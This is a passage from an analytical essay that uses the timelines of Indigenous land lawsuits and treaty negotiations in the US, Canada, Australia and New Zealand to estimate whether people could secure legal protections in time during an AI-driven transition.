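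In September 1970 state officers used tear gas on a fishing camp on the Puyallup River and jailed about 60 people. The local US attorney, Stan Pitkin, witnessed the raid. His office sued the state nine days later, according to the Confederated Umatilla Journal's *The Boldt Decision's impact on Indigenous rights, 50 years later*. In February 1974 Judge George Boldt ruled that the treaty tribes were entitled to up to half of the catch. The ruling took less than four years, probably because the tribes had written treaties and the federal government's support.

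State officials and other fishers resisted the Boldt decision. Winkel (2010), in *The Boldt Decision*, interviews Richard Whitney, a fisheries scientist who advised the judge through five difficult years of implementing it. Federal courts ended up supervising the fishery. The Supreme Court largely upheld the decision in 1979.

*Mabo* began in May 1982, when Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people sued for recognition that they owned their land on the Murray Islands, which Queensland had annexed in 1879. The Meriam still lived there but had lost legal title. Australian courts had treated the continent as land belonging to nobody, and as recently as 1971 a judge had rejected a claim by the Yolngu people of northern Australia. No statute barred the Meriam from suing, but they had little hope of winning.

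In 1985 Queensland's parliament tried to end the case by passing an act to extinguish, without compensation, any rights the islanders might have. The High Court struck it down in 1988 because it conflicted with a 1975 federal law against racial discrimination (National Indigenous Times, *What was the Mabo decision*). If the Meriam had sued before 1975, such an act might have defeated them. The court ruled for them by six to one on 3 June 1992. Mabo and another claimant, Celuia Mapo Salee, had died by then (HURIGHTS OSAKA, 1992).

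*Restoule* shows how long a fairly simple claim can take. In 1850 Anishinaabe nations north of Lakes Huron and Superior ceded a huge territory in return for a yearly payment, which the Crown promised to raise if the land produced enough revenue. The Crown raised it to $4 a person in 1875 and did not raise it again, while mining and logging companies made fortunes there. The Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Huron nations in 2014. In July 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Crown had broken its promise.

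The Huron nations had already settled for C$10 billion. The court gave the governments six months to propose compensation for the Superior nations, who rejected the resulting offer of C$3.6 billion. After 23 years in court, the Superior nations had won their case but still did not know how much they would receive.

***Cowichan Tribes*** concerns a former village on the Fraser River, in what is now the city of Richmond. The Crown began granting the land to settlers and officials in 1871. On 7 August 2025 the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, recognised the Cowichan's title to about 300 hectares. The judge found that the Crown's and the city's titles there were invalid and that the government had wrongly granted private titles. According to Castanet's *B.C. and Cowichan chiefs start negotiations after landmark court ruling on title*, the Cowichan had not asked the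 court to cancel private ownership. They wanted to make the province negotiate over it, and talks have begun.

The federal and provincial governments and the city are appealing the Cowichan ruling. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a New Brunswick case in which an appeal court had ruled that judges could not declare Aboriginal title over private land. CityNews' *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general thinks this helps the province's appeal. The refusal did not settle the law for the rest of Canada, so the headline overstates it. In June a judge refused a landowner's request to reopen the Cowichan trial, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026). The appeals could easily take several more years.

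In these five claims, the median wait before filing was 103 years, and the median time in court was 11. In the claims other than the Black Hills, more than 80% of the total time passed before filing. The sample is small and doesn't represent the many claimants who lost, since everyone in it won at least one important ruling. The dates of dispossession are debatable, but moving any of them by twenty years would not change the pattern.

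People facing AI can already sue governments and firms, hire lawyers and raise money. If they could file as soon as the pressure began, $P$ for litigation would be about 10 years, so a case would end at about the same time as a decade-long transition. For a case to end by the close of a three-year transition, they would have to file about seven years before it began.

Courts usually refuse to hear complaints about harm that is neither happening nor imminent, so it is difficult to sue early. It's also unclear what the legal claim would be. The Lakota had a treaty, and the Meriam could show that their families had held the land for generations. But most of the individual steps in gradual disempowerment would be legal, such as a company replacing its managers with software or a minister taking advice from it. Someone who lost influence this way would have nothing to sue over unless a legislature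 had already created a right to human control over certain decisions. Even if people were free to go to court, they might wait years for a law that gave them a claim.

### The Cherokees, 1827 to 1838

The Cherokees had a legal claim, money and one of the best lawyers in the country, and they won quickly. In December 1827, a few months after the Cherokees adopted a constitution, Georgia's legislature declared that the state owned their land. A year later it extended the state's authority over their territory, and in 1829 it declared Cherokee laws void from June 1830. The Cherokee government hired William Wirt, a former US attorney general, who asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing these laws.

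In March 1831 the Court refused to decide the case. The Constitution let foreign states sue a U.S. state directly in the Supreme Court, but Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Cherokees were not a foreign state. He called them a "domestic dependent nation".

Their allies soon found another way to bring the dispute before the Supreme Court. Georgia had ordered white people living in Cherokee territory to obtain a licence and swear loyalty to the state. Two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, refused, and in September 1831 a Georgia court sentenced them to four years' hard labour. They could appeal because a state court had convicted them. On 3 March 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The question was almost purely legal, so the case did not need 513 days of evidence. The judgment came less than six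 months after the convictions and a little over four years after Georgia first claimed the land.

Georgia ignored the ruling and kept the missionaries in prison. The Court had finished its term and would not sit again until January 1833, and it had few means of forcing a state to obey. President Andrew Jackson wanted the Cherokees gone. He wrote to a friend that the decision "has fell still born", though he probably never made the famous remark that Marshall should enforce it himself. By the end of 1832 he was also confronting South Carolina over its refusal to collect federal tariffs, and he did not want Georgia to side with the state. The missionaries' supporters urged them to give up, and they accepted a pardon in January 1833.

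Meanwhile, Georgia had surveyed the Cherokee country, and in October 1832, seven months after the judgment, it began distributing the land to white citizens by lottery. Winners moved onto farms where Cherokee families were still living. In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees, who had no authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up all the nation's land in the east. Some of them had concluded that the court victory was worthless and that staying would be worse than leaving. More than 15,000 Cherokees signed petitions against the treaty, but the Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838 the army rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees and sent about 16,000 west. A common estimate is that 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey.

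A judgment protects people only once someone enforces it, so $P$ has to include the years that takes. Nobody with the power to enforce the judgment in the Cherokees' case wanted to. The case took about four years and the loss about ten, so if $P$ included only the case, it would be well below $L$ even with no head start, and the formula used earlier would wrongly imply that the Cherokees were in time.

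Washington State's officials resisted Judge Boldt about as stubbornly as Georgia had resisted Marshall. But the federal government had brought the fishing case, and federal judges were willing to run the fishery until the state gave in. People who win a case against an AI company or a ministry will need the same support from their own government. They may not get it if that government relies on the systems they are suing over, or fears falling behind a rival that uses them. Delay also makes judgments harder to enforce. Once thousands of voters had won Cherokee farms in Georgia's lottery, enforcing Marshall's judgment would have meant evicting them. A government whose hospitals and tax offices already ran on AI would have similar trouble enforcing a ruling against those systems.

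*Worcester* later helped tribes across the country, and American courts still cite it when they decide how far a state's laws reach into tribal land. But the Cherokee Nation's capital is now in Oklahoma, more than 900 kilometres from the land the case was about.

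## How long treaty negotiations took

In Canada, negotiating a treaty has usually taken longer than a lawsuit, even though the two sides can reach a deal without proving who occupied which land in 1846. The five lawsuits compared above spent a median of 11 years in court, while the negotiations that produced a modern treaty took about 15 years on average. A few agreements, in Canada and elsewhere, took only three or four years, in cases where a government badly needed the land for a large project.

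### The steps of a modern treaty

The land open to modern treaties lies mainly in British Columbia, the northern territories, and parts of Quebec and Labrador. In 2014 the federal government asked Douglas Eyford, a Vancouver lawyer, to review the process. Eyford (2015), in *A New Direction*, sets out what happens once a claim enters it:

1. The nation, Canada and the province or territory sign a framework agreement, which lists the subjects to negotiate and a work plan.
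2. They reach an agreement in principle on the main terms, including land and money. It is not legally binding.
3. They turn those terms into a final agreement. The one for the Tla'amin, on the coast north of Vancouver, has 26 chapters and runs to several hundred pages.
4. They ratify it. The nation's members vote first, the province or territory approves it next, and Canada goes last.
5. Parliament passes a law to give the treaty effect, and the parties start carrying it out.

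The province's agreement matters because the province usually owns most of the land. British Columbia owns 94% of its land, and the federal government owns about 1%. British Columbia also has its own version of the process, which opened in 1993 under an independent treaty commission. A nation there doesn't have to show evidence of its rights before talks begin.

### The numbers to 2015, and since

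Between 1973 and 2015 Canada accepted 122 claims for negotiation and completed 26 agreements. Eyford found 75 negotiations still open, more than 80% of which had lasted over ten years. The 15-year average covers only completed negotiations, so it understates how long a nation entering the process should expect to wait. When the House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs began its *Indigenous Land Rights* study in 2017, an official put the average at about 18 years. Eyford told the committee that three to five years should be enough.

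At the pace of those first 42 years, finishing the 75 open negotiations would take another 120 years. Eyford expected many of them to end without a treaty. British Columbia's negotiators had hoped to finish by 2000, but in 2015 Eyford thought no more than ten of the province's 53 negotiations were likely to succeed in the foreseeable future.

According to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive Claims* page, the finished treaties have brought Indigenous ownership of more than 600,000 square kilometres of land and payments of over C$3.2 billion. Most of that land is in the far north, where few settlers wanted it. The Inuit of Nunavut received 356,000 square kilometres in 1993, while the Tsawwassen, whose territory lies in the suburbs of Vancouver, received seven square kilometres in 2007.

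Aboriginal Affairs and Northern Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Process for Negotiating Comprehensive Land Claims* (2013) lists 26 completed agreements and predicts that the number will rise significantly in the near future. The total was only 27 in 2026, with more than 70 groups still negotiating, according to Pravda.ru's *Canada's House of Commons passes bill creating independent modern treaty commissioner*. A Russian news site is a poor authority on Canadian treaties, and counts differ over which self-government agreements to include, but the total fits what has happened in British Columbia. The last treaty to take effect there was the Tla'amin's in 2016. That year the Yale First Nation decided not to bring its treaty into force, although it was already law. After 33 years, three treaties from the province's process are in operation.

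The next treaty is likely to be with the K'ómoks, a nation of about 350 people on Vancouver Island. They entered the treaty process in 1994 and reached an agreement in principle in 2012. In 2019 the parties signed a further agreement to speed up the talks, according to the BC Treaty Commission's *K'ómoks Treaty Introduced into the BC Legislature* (2026), and they initialled a treaty in 2024. K'ómoks members approved it in March 2025 with more than 83% of the vote. The province approved it on 28 May 2026, according to the BC Treaty Commission's *K'ómoks Treaty Receives Royal Assent in the BC Legislature* (2026), so only the federal Parliament still had to approve it. Narcity's *B.C. tables treaty legislation after 30-year negotiation with K’omoks First Nation* (2026) reports that the treaty could take effect in 2028 at the earliest, 34 years after the talks began. It covers about 3,400 hectares,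 all of which the province or the nation already owned, so the delay was not caused by buying out private owners.

Two neighbouring nations in the north-west of the province, the Kitselas and the Kitsumkalum, also initialled treaties in 2024. The Kitselas had been negotiating since 1993. The treaty commission expected the provincial legislature to deal with both treaties in the autumn of 2026, but the premier called an early election and lost it on 24 October. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Next premier pledges to work with First Nations* (2026) reports that the winning Conservatives had promised to repeal the 2019 act that commits the province to the UN Declaration. Bills that have not passed lapse at an election, so any treaty still before the legislature must restart that step under the new government. A month after the election, the First Nations Summit (2026), which represents nations in the treaty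 process, said that important questions remained about the future of existing agreements.

### The Nisga'a, 1887 to 2000

The Nisga'a live in the Nass Valley, near the Alaskan border. In 1887 their chiefs travelled to the provincial capital, Victoria, to ask for a treaty and self-government, but Premier William Smithe turned them down. They formed a land committee, which petitioned the Privy Council in London in 1913 and never got a ruling. The 1927 ban on raising money for claims stopped most open work on theirs until 1951. Frank Calder, a Nisga'a politician, helped found a tribal council in 1955, and it sued the province in 1967.

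The trial and appeal courts both dismissed the Calder case. In January 1973 six of the seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that Aboriginal title existed in Canadian law, but they split three to three on whether the Nisga'a still had it. The seventh rejected the case because the Nisga'a had not obtained the province's permission to sue. The Nisga'a lost, but the federal government could not be confident of winning the next such case, and the lands without treaties covered a large part of the country. That August the government announced that it would negotiate.

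Canada began treaty talks with the Nisga'a in 1976. British Columbia, which owned nearly all the land in question, refused to take part until 1990. The three parties reached an agreement in principle in 1996 and initialled the treaty in 1998. Nisga'a members, the provincial legislature and Parliament then approved it in turn, and it came into force on 11 May 2000.

The Nisga'a president, Eva Clayton, has called this a 113-year journey. For the first 86 years no government would negotiate, and for the next 17 the province still refused. The three parties that had to sign the treaty then bargained for eight years, and ratification took two more. An estimate of $P$ for treaty negotiation could therefore be 10 years or 113, depending on whether it includes the time spent persuading the other side to negotiate.

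The Nisga'a received C$253 million and about 2,000 square kilometres, around 8% of the land they had claimed. They owed C$60 million in loans for the negotiation. They also gained the power to make their own laws on many subjects. They still have to press Canada to keep its treaty promises, and Windspeaker's *Treaty Nations seek relief from costly disputes* (2026) reports that this uses time and money that could go to services. A bill to create an independent commissioner to check on such promises passed the House of Commons in September 2026.

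### Waikato-Tainui, 1865 to 1995

The Waikato tribes of New Zealand's North Island supported a Māori king, whom several tribes had chosen in 1858 partly to stop further land sales. British and colonial troops invaded Waikato territory in 1863, and in 1865 the government confiscated about 1.2 million acres. It later returned about a quarter of the land, often to individuals rather than to the tribes. King Tāwhiao went to London in 1884 to ask Queen Victoria for redress. She did not meet him, and British ministers referred the matter back to the colony's government.

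A royal commission found in the 1920s that the Waikato confiscation had been excessive. In 1946 Parliament set compensation at about £5,000 a year, with no protection against inflation, and officials treated the grievance as closed.

In 1975 Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi. At first it could consider only events after 1975, which excluded the confiscations and almost every other large loss of land. In 1985 Parliament allowed it to consider events back to 1840. For most claims the Tribunal can only make recommendations, but its findings put pressure on governments to settle.

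Robert Mahuta filed the Waikato-Tainui claim in 1987. The government was then turning state industries into companies it could sell, including a coal company with mines on confiscated land. In 1989 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Crown could not dispose of that land without first protecting the claim. The tribes then negotiated with the government without waiting for the Tribunal to hear their case. In May 1995, eight years after Mahuta filed the claim and 130 years after the confiscation, they signed a settlement worth NZ$170 million, with land and a formal apology.

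The coal ruling gave the tribes something to bargain with, and the government had another reason to settle. In December 1994 it had proposed to cap all historical Treaty settlements at a total of NZ$1 billion. Māori around the country rejected the cap, so a large agreement with a prominent group of tribes was useful evidence that the policy could work.

### Why most talks took so long

Canada's negotiators can offer only what their mandate allows. Up to 40 federal departments and agencies have a say in that mandate, and Cabinet has to approve the deal at several stages. Eyford found that each approval could easily take two years or more, and that three agreements in principle had waited over two years for a federal signature. The official who gave the 18-year average attributed only two of those years to federal approvals, which is hard to reconcile with Eyford's account. The official's figure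 is probably less reliable, since it measures a delay caused by the official's own department.

Negotiators also change during long talks. Federal negotiators stay about seven years on average, and Indigenous witnesses told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs that they had to start over with each new one. Indigenous negotiators tend to stay longer, but those who began talks for the Northlands Denesuline First Nation died before reaching an agreement.

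Overlapping claims cause much of the remaining trouble. Neighbouring peoples often hunted and fished in the same places, so a treaty with one may damage the rights of another. Narcity's *B.C. has tabled provincial ratification legislation for Kitselas First Nation treaty* (2026) reports that a group of neighbouring nations asked the province to stop the Kitselas treaty, which they said would affect more than 90% of their title and ancestral rights. Since 2004 Canadian courts have required governments to consult nations whose rights may be affected in this way. Some witnesses before the committee objected to the word "overlap", because sharing good land was normal and the hard boundaries came from outsiders. Federal law made the problem worse in British Columbia by dividing larger peoples into some 200 small bands, many of which now make separate claims.

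Until recently, negotiating also put nations into debt. Canada lent them much of the money for lawyers and researchers and took repayment out of the eventual settlement. By 2015 the average loan was about C$10 million. The Yale First Nation, with about 160 people, owed C$6.5 million against a payment of C$12.9 million. Leaving the talks could trigger repayment, so some nations stayed in the process without negotiating. Canada replaced the loans with grants in 2018 and promised in 2019 to forgive the old ones. Three British Columbia treaties were initialled in 2024, after that change, but they are weak evidence that debt was the main obstacle because they had been under negotiation for about thirty years.

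Members can also vote a treaty down. The Lheidli T'enneh of central British Columbia rejected a finished agreement in 2007 and a revised one in 2018. A vote takes time, but the Lakota's loss of the Black Hills shows the danger of not holding one. Voters had reason to be careful, because a treaty is meant to be permanent and the law was moving in their favour. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada recognised the Tsilhqot'in people's title to a large area of central British Columbia, the first ruling of its kind. A nation that had signed a treaty a year earlier would have fixed its rights without knowing about the ruling.

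The government had less reason to hurry than any nation did. During the talks it kept the land, and companies kept logging and mining it under provincial permits. The responsible federal department spent an average of C$22.9 million a year on its part in all the negotiations combined, which is very little for a national government. Eyford attributes the delay to a lack of urgency on every side and notes that negotiating also brought some communities steady funding and jobs. That explains why some nations were in no rush to end the talks, but not why the province stayed out of them until 1990.

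### Alaska and James Bay

The United States bought Russia's claim to Alaska in 1867 and left Native land rights there unsettled for a century. When Alaska became a state in 1959, it gained the right to choose more than 100 million acres of federal land. Native villages claimed much of the land it chose, and in 1966 their regional organisations formed the Alaska Federation of Natives. The US Secretary of the Interior, Stewart Udall, began holding up transfers to the state so that Congress could deal with the claims first.

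In 1968 oil companies announced a huge discovery at Prudhoe Bay on the Arctic coast. They needed an 800-mile pipeline across disputed land, and in 1970 a federal judge blocked a permit for part of the route at the request of a Native village. The companies now had a reason to lobby for a settlement. President Nixon signed the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act in December 1971, less than four years after the discovery.

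Quebec's premier, Robert Bourassa, announced a vast hydroelectric project east of James Bay in April 1971. The Cree and Inuit who lived there had never ceded the land, and nobody had consulted them. They went to court, and in November 1973 Justice Albert Malouf ordered work to stop. A higher court suspended his order a week later, but the lawsuit still threatened the project's financing and timetable, and serious negotiations followed. The parties reached an agreement in principle within a year and signed the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement in November 1975.

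| Negotiation | Counted from | Counted to | Years | What the government needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Oil discovery, 1968 | Act of Congress, 1971 | 3 | Undisputed land for a pipeline |
| James Bay | Project announced, 1971 | Agreement signed, 1975 | 4 | Land for dams and reservoirs |
| Waikato-Tainui | Coal ruling, 1989 | Settlement signed, 1995 | 6 | Freedom to sell state-owned land |
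| Nisga'a | Province joined, 1990 | Treaty initialled, 1998 | 8 | Legal certainty, with no deadline |
| K'ómoks | Entered process, 1994 | Treaty initialled, 2024 | 30 | Legal certainty, with no deadline |
| Kitselas | Entered process, 1993 | Treaty initialled, 2024 | 31 | Legal certainty, with no deadline |

### Whether need makes talks quick

These cases support the idea that talks go quickly when the stronger side needs something, but six hand-picked negotiations are not enough to prove it. The starting points also differ. The Alaska figure would be five years if counted from the founding of the Native federation, or 104 years if counted from the American purchase.

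When the stronger side can simply take what it needs, urgency speeds up the taking rather than the negotiations. The United States wanted the gold in the Black Hills at least as urgently as it later wanted Alaskan oil. In Alaska, a cabinet secretary and a federal judge blocked the oil pipeline until Congress acted, but nobody in government kept miners out of the Black Hills for long.

The stronger side must also have no easier way to get what it needs. Mining and energy companies in British Columbia need the cooperation of First Nations, because courts can halt a project if the government has not consulted those nations properly. Yet few treaties have resulted. A company or the province can instead sign a much narrower agreement about a single mine or pipeline, often within a few years, that leaves the larger claim open.

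The Mackenzie Valley in the Northwest Territories is a useful comparison because the urgency there went away. Companies proposed a gas pipeline through the valley in 1974. Justice Thomas Berger, who led a federal inquiry, recommended in 1977 that Canada wait ten years and settle Native claims first, and the project stalled. The Inuvialuit signed an agreement in 1984, the Gwich'in in 1992, and the Sahtu Dene and Métis a year or two later. The Dehcho First Nations, further up the valley, were still negotiating in the 2020s. The delay protected these groups' land from the pipeline but also removed the main reason to negotiate quickly.

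Quick agreements also had drawbacks. Alaska Natives kept about 12% of the state and received US$962.5 million for their claims to the rest, roughly three dollars an acre. The act ended their Aboriginal title and hunting rights and gave the land to new corporations instead of tribal governments. The federation's delegates voted to accept it, but Alaska Natives as a whole did not vote. In Quebec, construction continued throughout the talks and weakened the Cree's position each month. They and the Inuit received payments and hunting rights over a wide area, but they owned less than a tenth of it, and some Inuit villages refused to accept the agreement. Native nations in the United States had similarly lost bargaining power in the nineteenth century, and their terms worsened too.

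### What people could withhold from AI-run firms and states

If an AI transition took ten years, an 18-year negotiation would have to start eight years before it to finish by its end. A four-year negotiation could start when the transition did and finish six years before it ended. Whether people could get a four-year negotiation depends on what they have that AI-run firms and states need.

People now have a great deal of bargaining power because firms and governments could not run without them. If AI erodes that dependence, as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, their bargaining power would fall during the transition. A strike by accountants might stop a company early in the transition but barely affect it by the end.

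Land and electricity might last longer as sources of bargaining power, because data centres need both and local governments can refuse permits. But a company that cannot build in one county can usually try the next, whereas the Prudhoe Bay pipeline had to start where the oil was. A town's refusal would probably win its residents better terms but have little effect on the pace of AI. National governments could do more, particularly the few that have advanced chip factories on their territory.

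People's strongest leverage is probably legal authority. A firm run by AI still needs courts to enforce its contracts and a state to recognise its property, and people could make both depend on human consent to certain decisions. Alaska Natives used similar leverage when they relied on a cabinet secretary and a judge to stop an oil company they could not stop themselves. A legal requirement for human consent would work the same way only while the officials enforcing it were independent of the firms and systems it restrained.

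It would also matter whether people gave up that power to consent all at once or kept it. Alaska Natives surrendered their title in a single act. The James Bay Cree also gave up theirs, but the 1975 agreement left them with hunting rights and a role in environmental review. They used both in a long campaign against a second group of dams, which Quebec shelved in 1994. When the province wanted to divert another river a few years later, it negotiated first. In February 2002, after months of talks, it agreed to pay the Cree about C$3.5 billion over 50 years in return for their consent and an end to their lawsuits over the first agreement.

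## Which delays could be shortened

Alaska Natives and the James Bay Cree got agreements within about four years because powerful organisations urgently needed their land, and better paperwork had little to do with it. Most claims take far longer, and part of that time goes on research and drafting that AI could do quickly. How many years this would save depends on what causes the rest of the delay.

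### Four kinds of delay

AI tools should speed up research, drafting and translation the most, because these are mostly desk work. The Indian Claims Commission's land valuations took years of such work, and modern treaties are long documents to draft. Some research still has to be done away from a desk, such as dating the trees on Nootka Island and recording what elders remember. Translation will probably improve more slowly in languages with little written text.

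Hearings, deliberation and votes depend on people. A court can sit on more days, and a clear summary can help people get through a long treaty. But much of the time goes to understanding a proposal and arguing about it, which people do about as fast as they ever did. Hurrying them is also risky. Lheidli T'enneh members twice turned down agreements that would have bound them permanently.

Waiting includes queues, as when a file sits in a ministry, and obstruction, as when a government refuses to talk. It is easy to mistake this time for part of the steps before and after it. Fourteen months passed between the K'ómoks members' vote on their treaty and the provincial legislature's, but neither vote took that long. More judges and officials can shorten a queue. Obstruction ends when the government changes its mind or loses the power to obstruct, and better documents rarely lead to either.

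The slowest delay is the wait for one generation to replace another. Nothing speeds that up, and longer lives would slow it down. A movement can avoid this wait only by persuading people who are already alive, as happened with same-sex marriage.

### Adding up the stages

If the stages of a claim follow one another, the new total time is

$$T_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

where $t_i$ is the number of years stage $i$ takes now and $s_i$ is how many times faster it becomes. A stage that stays the same has a speed-up of 1, and a stage that slows down has a speed-up below 1. Computer engineers use the same sum, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it improves.

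Canada's completed modern treaties took an average of 15 years to negotiate. No published breakdown of that time seems to exist, but a hypothetical 15-year negotiation might consist of 5 years of research and drafting, 4 of consultation and votes, and 6 of waiting. If AI made the research and drafting ten times faster, the total would fall to 0.5 + 4 + 6 = 10.5 years. Cutting the waiting to 2 years as well would bring it to 6.5.

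| Version of the negotiation | Total years | Head start needed for a ten-year transition | Head start needed for a three-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 15 | 5 years | 12 years |
| Desk work ten times faster | 10.5 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| Waiting also cut to 2 years | 6.5 | None | 3.5 years |
| Instant desk work and no waiting | 4 | None | 1 year |

In a slow transition lasting several decades, even the 15-year version would finish in time. In a decade-long transition, speeding up the desk work alone would almost be enough to finish in time. No version would finish within a fast transition, because the four years of consultation and votes would last longer than the transition itself.

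The quality of the tools makes little difference here. If they sped up desk work threefold instead of tenfold, the total would be 11.7 years, and if they made it instant, the total would still be 10. How the 15 years divide among desk work, human steps and waiting matters much more. If desk work took 10 years, human steps 3 and waiting 2, speeding up desk work tenfold would cut the total to 6 years. Eyford's account of federal approvals that easily took two years each suggests that waiting takes up a large part of Canadian negotiations, but he did not measure its share of the total.

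The sum also starts only when both sides are at the table, and getting there took the Nisga'a far longer than the bargaining did.

### Institutions that speed up less than technology

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect this mismatch to be a general problem. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If every process sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner, but people would still think and learn at their old speed, and politicians would still serve terms of several years. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century's technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

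MacAskill and Moorhouse think that new treaties and institutions could still take years to negotiate, even with help from AI systems far more capable than people. Purchasing rules or worries about data privacy might keep officials from using such systems, and some officials would ignore advice they disliked. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this argument with historical examples but don't test it on actual negotiations. It fits the Canadian record, in which the slowest steps were often approvals by people who had other things to do.

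In their scenario, technology changes at ten times the usual pace, so a 6.5-year negotiation would span 65 years of ordinary technological change, about as much as separates the first transistor radios from the smartphones of 2019. Terms that made sense when the talks began could be obsolete before anyone signed them. The parties would then have to repeat some stages, adding time that the sum of stages leaves out. A permanent treaty would also be a poor fit for such a period.

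MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about cases where deals fail because the parties cannot find or trust each other. AI systems could act as brokers, and new technology could help each side check that the other was keeping its promises, which would shorten some delays. These tools would have done little for the Nisga'a before 1990, because the main obstacle was that British Columbia was content to keep the land.

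Persuasion might change people's views faster than one generation replaces another. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But a movement would need people to hold their new view until the vote and for years afterwards. Its opponents could use the same method.

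### Faster writing and human review

Software is a good place to look for this kind of bottleneck because AI has greatly sped up one stage and programmers keep records of the later ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

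Developers who adopted the full range of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) but published only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions of a program). The gain shrank at each stage where people had to check, combine and approve the work.

Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At any value below one, even unlimited AI output brings a limited gain. They also found more new apps in the major app marketplaces but no increase in total use. They warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields. A developer can release a faulty program and fix it the next week, but a treaty is harder to correct,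 which should make its human stages harder to hurry.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are batches of changes that a developer submits for approval. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many. The company's total had tripled while its pool of reviewers had grown by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

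The company kept up by giving much of the reviewing to AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and still approved about half without comment. The company merged roughly the same proportion of changes and did not have to undo more of them later. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that merge and reversal rates miss many defects.

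A human step can therefore get much faster if people do less of it. A government could shorten consultation or legislative scrutiny the same way, and the four years in the example might shrink to a few months. This may be a good trade for a software company, but it would be a strange one for people trying to keep their influence over AI, because they exercise that influence through consultation and votes. An AI summary that helps voters understand a long treaty is useful. But the reviewers at this company never decided to stop reading closely. They had twice as much to read, and approving without comment was quicker.

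### More claims in the same courts

Courts are closer to the Indigenous cases, and AI has already changed the mix of cases they receive. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers brought or defended about 11% of these cases for about two decades, and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se*, which covers only plaintiffs, finds almost the same rise in about 2.8 million filings.

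The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. But in the second quarter of 2025, these cases generated 158% more docket entries (records of events such as motions, orders and hearing dates) per court in their first 180 days than before AI.

Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to it at about the same time. But a commercial detector found AI-generated text in 18% of complaints from early 2026 and in one of 800 from 2019 to 2022. The rise was also mostly in cases where the main task is to set out the facts clearly, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. There was almost no rise in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. A land claim that depends on who occupied an island in 1846 is more like a patent case.

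More optimistically, these figures suggest that federal courts absorbed the extra filings without an obvious slowdown. They were closing about twice as many self-represented cases within 180 days as before, with few additional judges. It is unclear whether judges gave each case as much attention.

Self-represented filings in the federal district of Vermont rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all of the growth came from petitions asking a judge to order the US immigration service to act, according to The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. People usually file such petitions when an agency has left their application undecided, so their attempts to end one delay added to the court's own queue. Shah and Levy treat Vermont as an outlier because a particular group of immigrants seems to have chosen its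 court deliberately.

Australia's workplace tribunal has coped less well. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) counts 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year, itself a record. The Commission expected its total workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years. The statement also mentions tight budgets and more applicants without lawyers, so AI is only one cause, though the tribunal's president, Adam Hatcher, thinks it is the main one. According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he found that ChatGPT could prepare a dismissal claim and a witness statement in under ten minutes. Preliminary research for the tribunal, described in Shannon and Rothfield's *Drowning in dismissal claims* (2026), suggests that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases use AI. The tribunal must also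 cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

Figures on the website of Australia's employment department, DEWR, show the effect on the tribunal, which processed 57% of applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. It was also taking longer to approve enterprise agreements, which set pay and conditions for a whole workplace. This second delay is more relevant to treaties, because a flood of individual claims seems to have slowed agreements that groups of workers had already negotiated.

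In the treaty example, if such a flood lengthened the six years of waiting by 70%, the total with tenfold faster desk work would be 0.5 + 4 + 10.2 = 14.7 years, and AI would have saved about four months. The calculation is crude, and treaty negotiators are unlikely to face a flood, because only a limited number of nations have claims to unceded land. Almost anyone could use a right to challenge decisions made by AI, so a flood is more likely there.

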